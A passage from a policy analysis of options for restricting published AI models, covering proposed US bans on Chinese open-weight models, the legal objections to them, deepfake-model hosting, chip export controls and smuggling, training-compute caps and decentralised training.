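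The legal duties of file-sharing sites are unsettled. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security policy, published a proposal for Congress to extend software liability to the distribution of AI models. The proposal left open how much responsibility a site like Hugging Face should bear. Under such a law the government would not need a list of banned models, because sites would screen what they host to avoid being sued. They would probably also delete some harmless models to be safe.

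Any rule on companies is hard to enforce because it is difficult to know which models they use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, after a seven-month investigation, reported that firms can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen family was the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face in mid-2026. A ban on Qwen would have to cover those derivatives too, or users could switch to one of them. If it did cover them, Hugging Face would have to delete a large share of what people upload.

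### What Washington considered and what it did

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the most sweeping proposal in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed American investors with its cheap R1 model. His bill would ban AI technology imports from China and exports to it, joint AI research with Chinese companies, and American investment in Chinese AI, according to his office (*Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*). TechInformed (2025) reports that the bill would make it illegal for individuals to download R1, with up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million for a person or $100 million for a company. Enforcing that against individuals would mean finding out what they keep on their own computers. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and wtfvote.us' *Decoupling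 America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since.

The Trump administration considered several quieter measures the same year, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). One would have put more Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all the measures.

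Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived these ideas. Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to the president, accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" in such cases, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

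Industry objected within days. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote to Kratsios and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arguing that a ban would raise American start-ups' costs while foreign competitors kept access. They cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. The survey shows that the cost would fall on existing products, though the network is not representative of American business.

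Nvidia, Microsoft and others made a broader argument in a letter published two days later. They warned that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and asked the government to deal with unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial measures. They also had money at stake. Thorbecke, in *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*, points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more developers run their own models, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn money by hosting them. Google and OpenAI, which both sell closed models, signed late.

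The White House then backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. The table shows the status of each measure as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Criminal ban on importing Chinese AI | In a Senate committee since January 2025 |
| Entity List designations for more Chinese AI laboratories | Considered in 2025 and 2026, not adopted |
| Liability for American hosts of Chinese models | Dropped in 2025 |
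| Supply-chain rules against Chinese open models | Drafted in 2025, then dropped |
| Ban on cloud companies' dealings with Chinese developers | Discussed in 2026, not adopted |
| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened in July 2026, not imposed |
| Official warning about Chinese laboratories | Issued in September 2026, about distillation only |
| Duty on companies to disclose their use of Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026 |
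| Ban in federal systems and contracts | Recommended in November 2026; an existing order covers DeepSeek |

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other developers. It advises American AI companies on protecting their models from copying, but does not tell anyone to stop using the Chinese developers' models.

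Under the disclosure idea, companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service software uses Qwen, would have to state on their websites that they rely on a Chinese model. Three people described the idea to Reuters, in a story carried by the Hindustan Times, but it was unclear whether it was gaining support. The rule would discourage the use of Chinese models through embarrassment, without requiring anyone to delete them, but it would affect only firms that care what customers think. According to the same story, a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

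The two House committees published 12 recommendations on 20 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, these included banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek's technology out of federal civilian agencies.

The US government has therefore acted more against future Chinese models than against those already public. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the November extension of chip limits to rented computing abroad could delay the next flagship models from Zhipu and Moonshot.

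Zhipu's experience suggests that adding more laboratories to the Entity List would have had little effect on the use of published weights. Zhipu is on the list, but Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Hugging Face used the company's GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an intrusion, and that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Zhipu's models. The list restricts what Americans supply to a company, not what they download from it. Listing Moonshot might have more effect on the use of its Kimi K3, because large hosts need a contract with the company.

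### Who the bad actors are

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a ban because he thinks it would miss the people he worries about. In the statement Anthropic published on 27 July, he wrote that his main fear is an authoritarian government building the world's most powerful models and using them for conquest or repression. Whether American businesses use an open model makes no difference to that threat, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but argues that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

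Besides compulsory safety tests, he proposed tighter control of chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. He concedes that the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

The little we know about recent attackers fits his premise. Britain's cybersecurity agency said recent AI-assisted attacks were cheap partly because of open models and resold accounts. The House committees describe breaches at several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule that stopped Airbnb from using Qwen would have had no effect on these attacks.

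However, Amodei's argument is about a ban on *use* by American businesses, which is different from a ban on *hosting*. A criminal without a data centre has to rent access to a model as large as K3, possibly from an American company that is acting lawfully. A hosting ban would remove that supplier. The criminal might find a foreign one instead, so the benefit is uncertain, but Amodei's premise does not rule out a benefit.

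His premise also leaves out harm to the businesses themselves. Just Security's article, by a former State Department official, cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Few commercial programming jobs mention such topics, so the direct risk to an ordinary firm is probably small, but the finding suggests that a model can have defects that its users would not think to look for.

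Amodei opposes a ban even though he admits it would protect companies like his from competition. That would make his opposition more persuasive, but the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Limits on chips and distillation would also slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals. These commercial interests don't make the argument about bad actors wrong, and people with the opposite interest, such as Nvidia's managers, reach the same conclusion.

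### Regulating conduct, not code

JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that the government should punish misuse of software rather than restrict the software itself. Prosecutors can already pursue people who use fake accounts to extract a model's outputs and, where the law applies, people who steal trade secrets. The government can restrict access to chips, and it can decline to buy Chinese products without stopping private firms from running public weights. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

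His strongest point is the practical question of how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or an altered version hosted in Europe. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, has already built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. If a ban covers every derivative, an American firm loses a product it spent money developing. If it covers only the original file, a host can avoid the ban by making small changes. A regulator could exempt models that have had a certain amount of further training, but an inspector would often struggle to establish where a renamed model came from.

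He also compares the alarm over Chinese models with earlier panics about encryption, Bitcoin and the free operating system Linux, which Microsoft's chief executive once likened to communism. The comparison shows that Washington has overestimated some dangers, but it is weaker evidence because each of those technologies had its own risks and none could plan a cyberattack.

Conduct rules also have a gap, because they work only when the police can reach the offender. The companies accused of distillation are in China, and many hackers work from countries that don't extradite them. So American law can deal far more easily with American offenders, who Amodei thinks are rare, than with the people who worry him. MacCarthy's proposal, discussed below, is meant to fill this gap by restricting the tool as well.

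### The speech objection

According to Slashdot, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, told CNBC that banning Chinese open models is "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available, and that a ban could raise free-speech problems. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that nobody knows yet whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

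Under the Third Circuit's approach to gun blueprints, a publisher has to show that a file expresses something. That looks harder for weights than for source code, since people can read a program but nobody reads trillions of numbers. Users' interest in receiving the weights may be easier to defend. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected people who wanted to receive material that the government thought harmful. It struck down a law under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it.

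The outcome in court could then depend largely on why the government wants the ban. Just Security's article objects that Chinese models repeat the Party's positions, such as denying the Tiananmen Square massacre, even when an American company runs them on its own machines. A ban for that reason would target ideas, and courts are most hostile to such bans. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, but the Court relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data. The article acknowledges that a model running on American hardware sends no data to China. A ban based on tests of a model's hacking ability or security flaws would not target ideas or rely on the risk of data collection.

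### MacCarthy's case for making a model scarce

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gives the fullest argument for banning some published models. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), he argues that Chinese models should not be banned as such but should face the same compulsory safety testing as any other model. Ten days later, in Tech Policy Press, he called a ban on open models as a category "a terrible idea" but argued that the government must be able to ban models that fail the tests, because the tests would otherwise be unenforceable.

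He replies to the usual objection, that bad actors would simply download a banned model, by arguing that they need somewhere to get it and somewhere to run it, and that the main providers of both are subject to American law. Once those companies drop the model, he argues, it goes underground and becomes as unattractive to ordinary users as stolen credit cards or anything else on the dark web. He compares this to the bans on guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images.

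His claim that people would have to go through those companies is too strong. Alibaba runs ModelScope, a Chinese site similar to Hugging Face that an American ban would not bind. People can run small models without a hosting company, and copies can spread abroad as the Liberator files did. His claim holds up much better for models that need a data centre, though there are data centres abroad. MacCarthy accepts that foreign facilities and customers are the real enforcement problem.

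Banned users can also switch in two ways, to another copy of the same model or to a different model that remains legal. That gives

share of misuse prevented = h × (1 − r) × (1 − d)

where h is the share of would-be misusers who depend on a host that the ban reaches, r is the share of those who find another copy, and d is displacement among the remainder, here to a different model. Suppose that h is 90% and r is 50%. If the ban covers one model and a similar one stays legal, d might be 80%, and the ban prevents 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 9% of the misuse. If it covers every model of similar ability, d might fall to 20%, and it prevents 36%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the choice of what to ban matters as much as enforcement.

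By this reasoning, MacCarthy's proposal is better designed than a ban on a single model or on a single country's models. British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3 was significantly less capable at hacking than the leading models. If K3 alone had been banned, hackers could still have used other open models, or better closed ones through illicit accounts. A ban on Chinese models would still allow American open models of equal ability. A rule covering every model that tests above a set level of danger would also remove the close substitutes, at least from mainstream hosts.

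MacCarthy's examples support him to different degrees. The ghost-gun record suggests that taking an easy product off the market can reduce its misuse even though determined people find alternatives. Child sexual abuse images are the closest parallel, because they are also files that can be copied without limit, and the law against them relies on hosts as well as prosecutions. But almost every country bans them, so a site that deletes them can expect foreign governments to pursue those who move elsewhere. Countries have no such agreement about AI models, so MacCarthy wants the United States and China to cooperate on dangerous ones, as they already do against child pornography networks and online scam centres. He thinks Washington would have more leverage if it required any model sold in the American market to pass a safety test.

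He also responds to the objection that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. He notes that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation. But only the provider of a closed model can cut off users who do this. A better reply would be to test the open model with its safeguards removed and base any ban on what it can do in that state.

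A ban on a public AI model would be obeyed mainly by lawful users, who are not its target. A bank or a hospital would stop using the model almost at once, because it has auditors and can be sued, but a hacker would keep using it. If the model failed its test by a wide margin, the loss to lawful users might be worth accepting. If it failed narrowly, or the test was poor, nearly all of the ban's burden would fall on those users for little gain in safety.

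The House committees want to act before such a cost grows. They compare Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American telephone carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress eventually had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison only partly fits, because the committees themselves estimate that replacing a model can take months, whereas removing the telephone equipment took years. Late action on models should therefore cost less. Finding the models is harder than replacing them, and a private inventory for regulators would help with that more than a notice on a company's website.

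Just Security's article takes a position between the committees and the industry. It argues that a rushed ban "is bound to fail", partly because nobody can recall weights and partly because a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies. It proposes that government testers publish results first, and that the Commerce Department then use its powers over foreign information technology to stop American firms from hosting the models that do badly. It suggests that two earlier uses of these powers could serve as precedents, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 and against Chinese technology in connected cars in 2025. But Kaspersky depended on selling subscriptions and updates, which a sales ban stops, while a published model needs neither.

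### Models built for sexual images

The clearest test of removing published models involves those altered to produce images of one particular real person, which few people defend. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the publicly downloadable ones in *Deepfakes on Demand*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute. On Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" at the end of 2024, with about 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. The targets included people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

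Only 14.5% of these models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had an openly pornographic one, but Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. The researchers think many of the models were intended for sexual images, though the total is not a count of pornography generators. They examined about 2,000 models of real people more closely and found that 96% depicted women. They found no sign that anyone depicted had consented. They could not measure how many images people made, and the figures leave out anything shared in private groups.

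The same study offers some evidence that a host's rules matter. Among the models examined by hand, about 18% of those on Civitai depicted an identifiable person, against about 4% on Hugging Face. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it represented. Civitai banned suggestive images of real people but not models capable of making them, so a page for such a model broke no rule if its sample pictures were innocent. The comparison is rough, since the researchers filtered the two sites differently and Civitai attracts people who mainly want to make pictures.

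Civitai was stricter about child sexual abuse images. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models intended to make them, and removing some 5 to 10 models a month. The researchers found no model on the site made to produce photorealistic images of minors. This suggests that a host can keep a type of model off its own pages if it screens uploads instead of waiting for complaints, though the findings don't show where the rejected uploaders went.

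In May 2025 Civitai stopped hosting models of real people. It told users that it needed the change to continue talks with payment companies, whose pressure proved more effective than Civitai's own earlier rules. In July the technology news site 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face, against that site's policy. If Civitai removed about as many models as the Oxford researchers had counted, roughly one in seven reappeared there. Others may survive in private collections, which nobody seems to have counted. Casual users could no longer find a ready-made model of a celebrity or a classmate on Civitai, but anyone with some skill could still make one.

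Britain has targeted people who possess a model as well as the sites that offer it. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Making or possessing the images was already illegal. The new offence lets police act against someone who has the tool but no images, much as the Australian laws on gun blueprints do.

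The offence covers only image models "made or adapted" for this purpose, so artists and companies can go on using ordinary ones, even those that somebody could misuse. A person commits the offence only by altering a model for this purpose or obtaining one that somebody else has altered. This avoids most of the burden on lawful users that makes a ban on Kimi K3 or Qwen contentious. However, ordinary models remain freely available for people to alter, and police will seldom discover an altered copy on a home computer unless they have searched it for another reason.

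## Limits on AI chips and computing power

A ban on a published model does not affect people who already have the file and a computer that can run it. Governments can try to control the computers instead, because every AI model needs computing power for training and each time somebody uses it.

Chips are easier to control than files. A copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing, whereas an H100, a high-end AI chip from the American company Nvidia, cost about $30,000 in 2025. Few companies make such chips, and ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Large collections of chips are also hard to hide, because they need so much electricity and cooling. Epoch AI worked out the size of a Chinese data centre by measuring its cooling equipment in satellite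 photographs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* ("China has the energy, but not the chips").

Export controls aim to keep chips out of a particular country. Registration rules let people own large clusters of connected chips but require them to report the clusters or admit inspectors. Ownership caps limit how many chips a private person may have. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The best-developed ownership cap is a proposal by researchers. Only the export controls have been in place long enough to judge.

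### What the United States lets China buy

The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2026 it loosened them and began to review licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers bought. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) reports that the department approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that 272,000 of these were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

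Many of these chips never arrived, partly because China restricted imports of the H200 to make its companies buy Chinese chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed older chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. China's own import restrictions therefore account for some of its chip shortage, which makes the effect of the American controls harder to isolate.

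Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China gets the equivalent of about 1 million H100s from foreign cloud companies this year and would get 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a summary of its study on ServerNews, a Russian technology site. The projection predates the November rule that extended American controls to remote use.

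Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to linked sites together, and that the rule also covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf. Data centres already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

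That limit is still fairly generous. An H100 can theoretically perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and Epoch AI assumes that developers get about 30% of that speed in training. At that rate, 750 H100s would take about eight months to perform the 9.7 × 10^24 operations that DeepSeek's V4-Pro probably needed. The rule would slow a training run of that size but would not prevent it, though the rule is a serious obstacle to anything much larger.

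### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has weakened the controls considerably. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the computing power in the country. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the high end smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI chips.

Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say disappeared or went to China illegally, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of these came from a single case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI then assumed that investigators detect around a quarter of such schemes, and allowed for false allegations and chips that never reached China. This raised the estimate to about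 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers reporters found selling banned chips in China by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000.

The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. The total is much smaller if investigators detect 80% of smuggling than if they detect 10%, and the evidence doesn't show which rate is right. Customs records give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

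Even so, 660,000 H100s were only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Chip smugglers have to buy, move and hide expensive hardware, and each shipment adds a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a model's weights need to be smuggled out of a country only once.

### China's own chips

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, called Ascend, but too few of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Its main constraint is a shortage of fast memory. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will make in 2028, its output that year would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

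The same gap is visible in data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Horinger is not China's biggest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another site in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, about 11% of Colossus 2's capacity. That site could triple in size by autumn 2027.

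Electricity does not hold China back. But Xataka reports that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work for the same power as the chips in Chinese data centres, so a Chinese data centre with the same electricity supply as an American one would have about 40% of its computing capacity.

DeepSeek's plans suggest that Chinese chips are already good enough to run models. TechNode (2026) reports that the company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, if Huawei can make them in time. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so the cluster would roughly match Horinger's present capacity. DeepSeek wants to use the chips to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them.

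Other Chinese companies may be further along with training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If that is true, the controls no longer stop China from training large models on its own hardware, though they still limit how many it can train.

### Few chips but a short lag

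Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China. Yet the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months this year.

One explanation is distillation, in which a new model learns from answers a stronger model has already produced, so its developer needs fewer chips. The technique is common and often lawful. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI sells tools for it (CNAS, 2026).

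The Institute for Progress tried to measure how much distillation helps. It found that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, according to *United States vs China*, a market commentator's summary (Heffernan, 2026). An advantage of that size would normally mean a lead of about 13 months, but the actual lead is about 6.5 months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation.

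If a country's lead grows with the logarithm of its advantage in computing power, as the usual patterns in AI training suggest, then

lead ≈ 13 months × (log R / log 16)

where R is how many times more computing power it has. A fourfold advantage gives 6.5 months. On this rough reckoning, distillation has been worth as much to Chinese developers as four times as many training chips. It also suggests that each doubling of China's computing power would shorten the American lead by a little over three months.

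The institute wants tighter controls, and it may overstate how much distillation helps Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent" and does not fully explain Chinese developers' progress. These developers have also found ways to train models with less computing power.

People disagree about what the chip controls have achieved. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, calls them "incredibly successful" and argues that Chinese models come close only because of talented staff, loopholes and distillation. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the controls to the rise of Chinese chips and of open-weight models that need less computing power. Hugging Face also has an interest, because it distributes those models. Both accounts could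 be true, since a shortage of chips can slow a company down and also lead it to use computing power more efficiently.

The controls have probably limited how many people Chinese companies can serve, how many experiments they can run and how large their biggest models can be. The size of the effect is unknown, because American companies would have had more chips even without the controls. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's. The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing strong open-weight models, and hackers can use these models without being in China or owning a chip that the controls cover.

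Supporters reply that the gap would be smaller without the limits. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make until 2028 or 2029. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, has proposed capping China's total computing power at 10% of America's. Based on Epoch AI's figures for each country's share, China is already at about 14%. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* objects that a country's total matters less than how many of the best chips one company can bring together, because ordinary chips cannot train a leading model.

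### Registering clusters and capping training

The strictest detailed proposal would apply everywhere, not just to a rival country. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They want to postpone, possibly for decades, AI that far exceeds humans at every mental task, because they think it could kill everybody.

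The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and informants, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have physical access to the monitored chips until engineers could build reliable monitoring into the chips.

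The treaty would also ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones of the same size.

| Model | FLOP used in training | Treatment of a new model of this size |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, trained over the internet | 6 × 10^22 | Needs approval and monitoring |
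| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10^24 | Banned |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | About 5 × 10^24 | Banned |
| DeepSeek's V4-Pro | About 9.7 × 10^24 | Banned |

Someone with a small unregistered cluster could train a model that needed approval, but would take a very long time to train a banned one. At 30% of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about 12 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and more than three years to reach 10^24.

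Hardly anyone would have to register a home computer in the first years, because a gaming graphics card is far below the limit. The treaty would affect small AI companies, many universities and nearly every developer of open-weight models. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay, estimated that most universities had a few hundred AI chips at most, which could still be well above the limit. The treaty would also affect people who want to run the largest open models themselves. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, slightly too little to hold Kimi K3 even at half a byte per parameter, though chips with more memory for the same speed could hold it.

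Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes AI more capable, because a fixed limit on chips would restrict developers less as training methods improved. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an equally good model falls threefold each year. To keep the same hold on what people could build, governments would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than 1 after three. At that point the treaty would begin to cover powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and say that they should not try. Governments would instead rely on the research ban, and check compliance through whistle-blowers and interviews with the researchers, who Scher and colleagues say number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

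This ban on research is the weakest part of the proposal. The limit on chips would leave home users unaffected only if governments could stop people from having and sharing ideas, which are harder to control than files. Every country with capable researchers would also have to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and suggest starting with reporting and confidence-building measures. Their strongest argument is that limits on training come too late once developers have trained a dangerous model, because governments then have to control who runs it as well.

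Any fixed threshold, like the size test in China's draft rules, covers more developers as computing power gets cheaper. Hyperdimensional points out that raising the threshold to spare start-ups would also exempt small models that have since become as capable as the large ones officials meant to control.

A cap on training would also do little about misuse of models that are already public. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that removing their safeguards takes far less computing power than any threshold would cover. The treaty could keep misuse from getting worse, but criminals would still have today's models. Gomes would prefer to build checks into chips to verify what kind of work they are doing and limit unapproved work. He accepts that many older chips lack such features and that the checks raise concerns about civil liberties.

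### Training a model over the internet

Registering large clusters works best if people need them. Decentralised training, which joins many separate computers over the ordinary internet, would weaken registration. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes this from distributed training, in which one company links several of its own data centres. A government can still find and regulate that company. In decentralised training, the machines belong to many contributors, and there may be nobody in charge.

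Training large models over the internet is difficult because the machines must exchange so much data. In ordinary training, each machine holds a copy of the model, processes a different batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. After every batch, the machines exchange these changes to keep the copies identical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long training would take on home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take about 8 days. Training requires about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

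Developers reduce the traffic between machines by having each one train alone for many batches before it exchanges anything. Their copies of the model diverge in the meantime, and the machines reconcile them by sharing the total change each has made. In one experiment, machines trained alone for up to 500 batches, which cut the traffic by up to 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, alternated between about 38 minutes of training alone and 7 minutes of synchronising.

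The machines also compress what they send. A change to a weight normally takes up 32 bits, but a machine can round it to 8 or 4, which cuts the traffic to a quarter or an eighth. It can also send only the most important changes. To limit the resulting error, it keeps a record of what it left out and adds that to later messages.

These savings make the training less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of machines. Going from one machine to eight wastes about as much as a 1.5-fold cut in computing power. If the pattern continues, n machines need

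1.5^(log₈ n)

times as many operations as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. For 10,000 machines that is about six times as many. Epoch AI still concludes that developers could probably train much larger models this way, even at the scale of today's leading ones, because they have not yet combined all the known methods.

Finding enough computers for decentralised training is harder. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth as much computing power as leading models such as Grok 4. Their computing power had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in around five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect decentralised training to catch up this decade.

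In Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, people lent their computers for protein research. A network of its peak size could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough for an earlier generation of leading models such as GPT-4. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27, enough for a leading model in 2025. But Bitcoin pays its contributors, and nobody has shown that a shared AI model could attract that much money. Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold. At 20-fold a year, they would reach the top of that range in under three years, so growth would probably have to slow before they caught up with the leading models.

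How much decentralised training threatens regulation depends on where the threshold is. Regulators of the most advanced models can probably ignore it for several years. It is a more immediate problem for the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP. The largest decentralised runs had already reached about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and, at that rate of growth, would pass the limit within about two months. Splitting a training run across providers can also hide its full size from each of them, which weakens thresholds that rely on cloud companies to report large customers.

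Kryś and colleagues expect the biggest companies to stay ahead, since they can adopt any improvement that decentralised projects discover and can afford far more chips. They therefore think export controls will remain useful. They worry more that there may be no way to shut down a network without an operator, though no project had become fully decentralised when they wrote.

### Leading abilities on a home computer

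Most people who want a capable model at home can download one instead of training it. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a model running on a gaming card could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. If the delay is still about that long, the hacking abilities that AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026 would reach home computers between October 2026 and April 2027, or somewhat later.

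An older comparison suggests a longer delay. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, reportedly with 1.8 trillion parameters. Hyperdimensional notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key tests 18 months later. A model of that size fits easily on a home computer.

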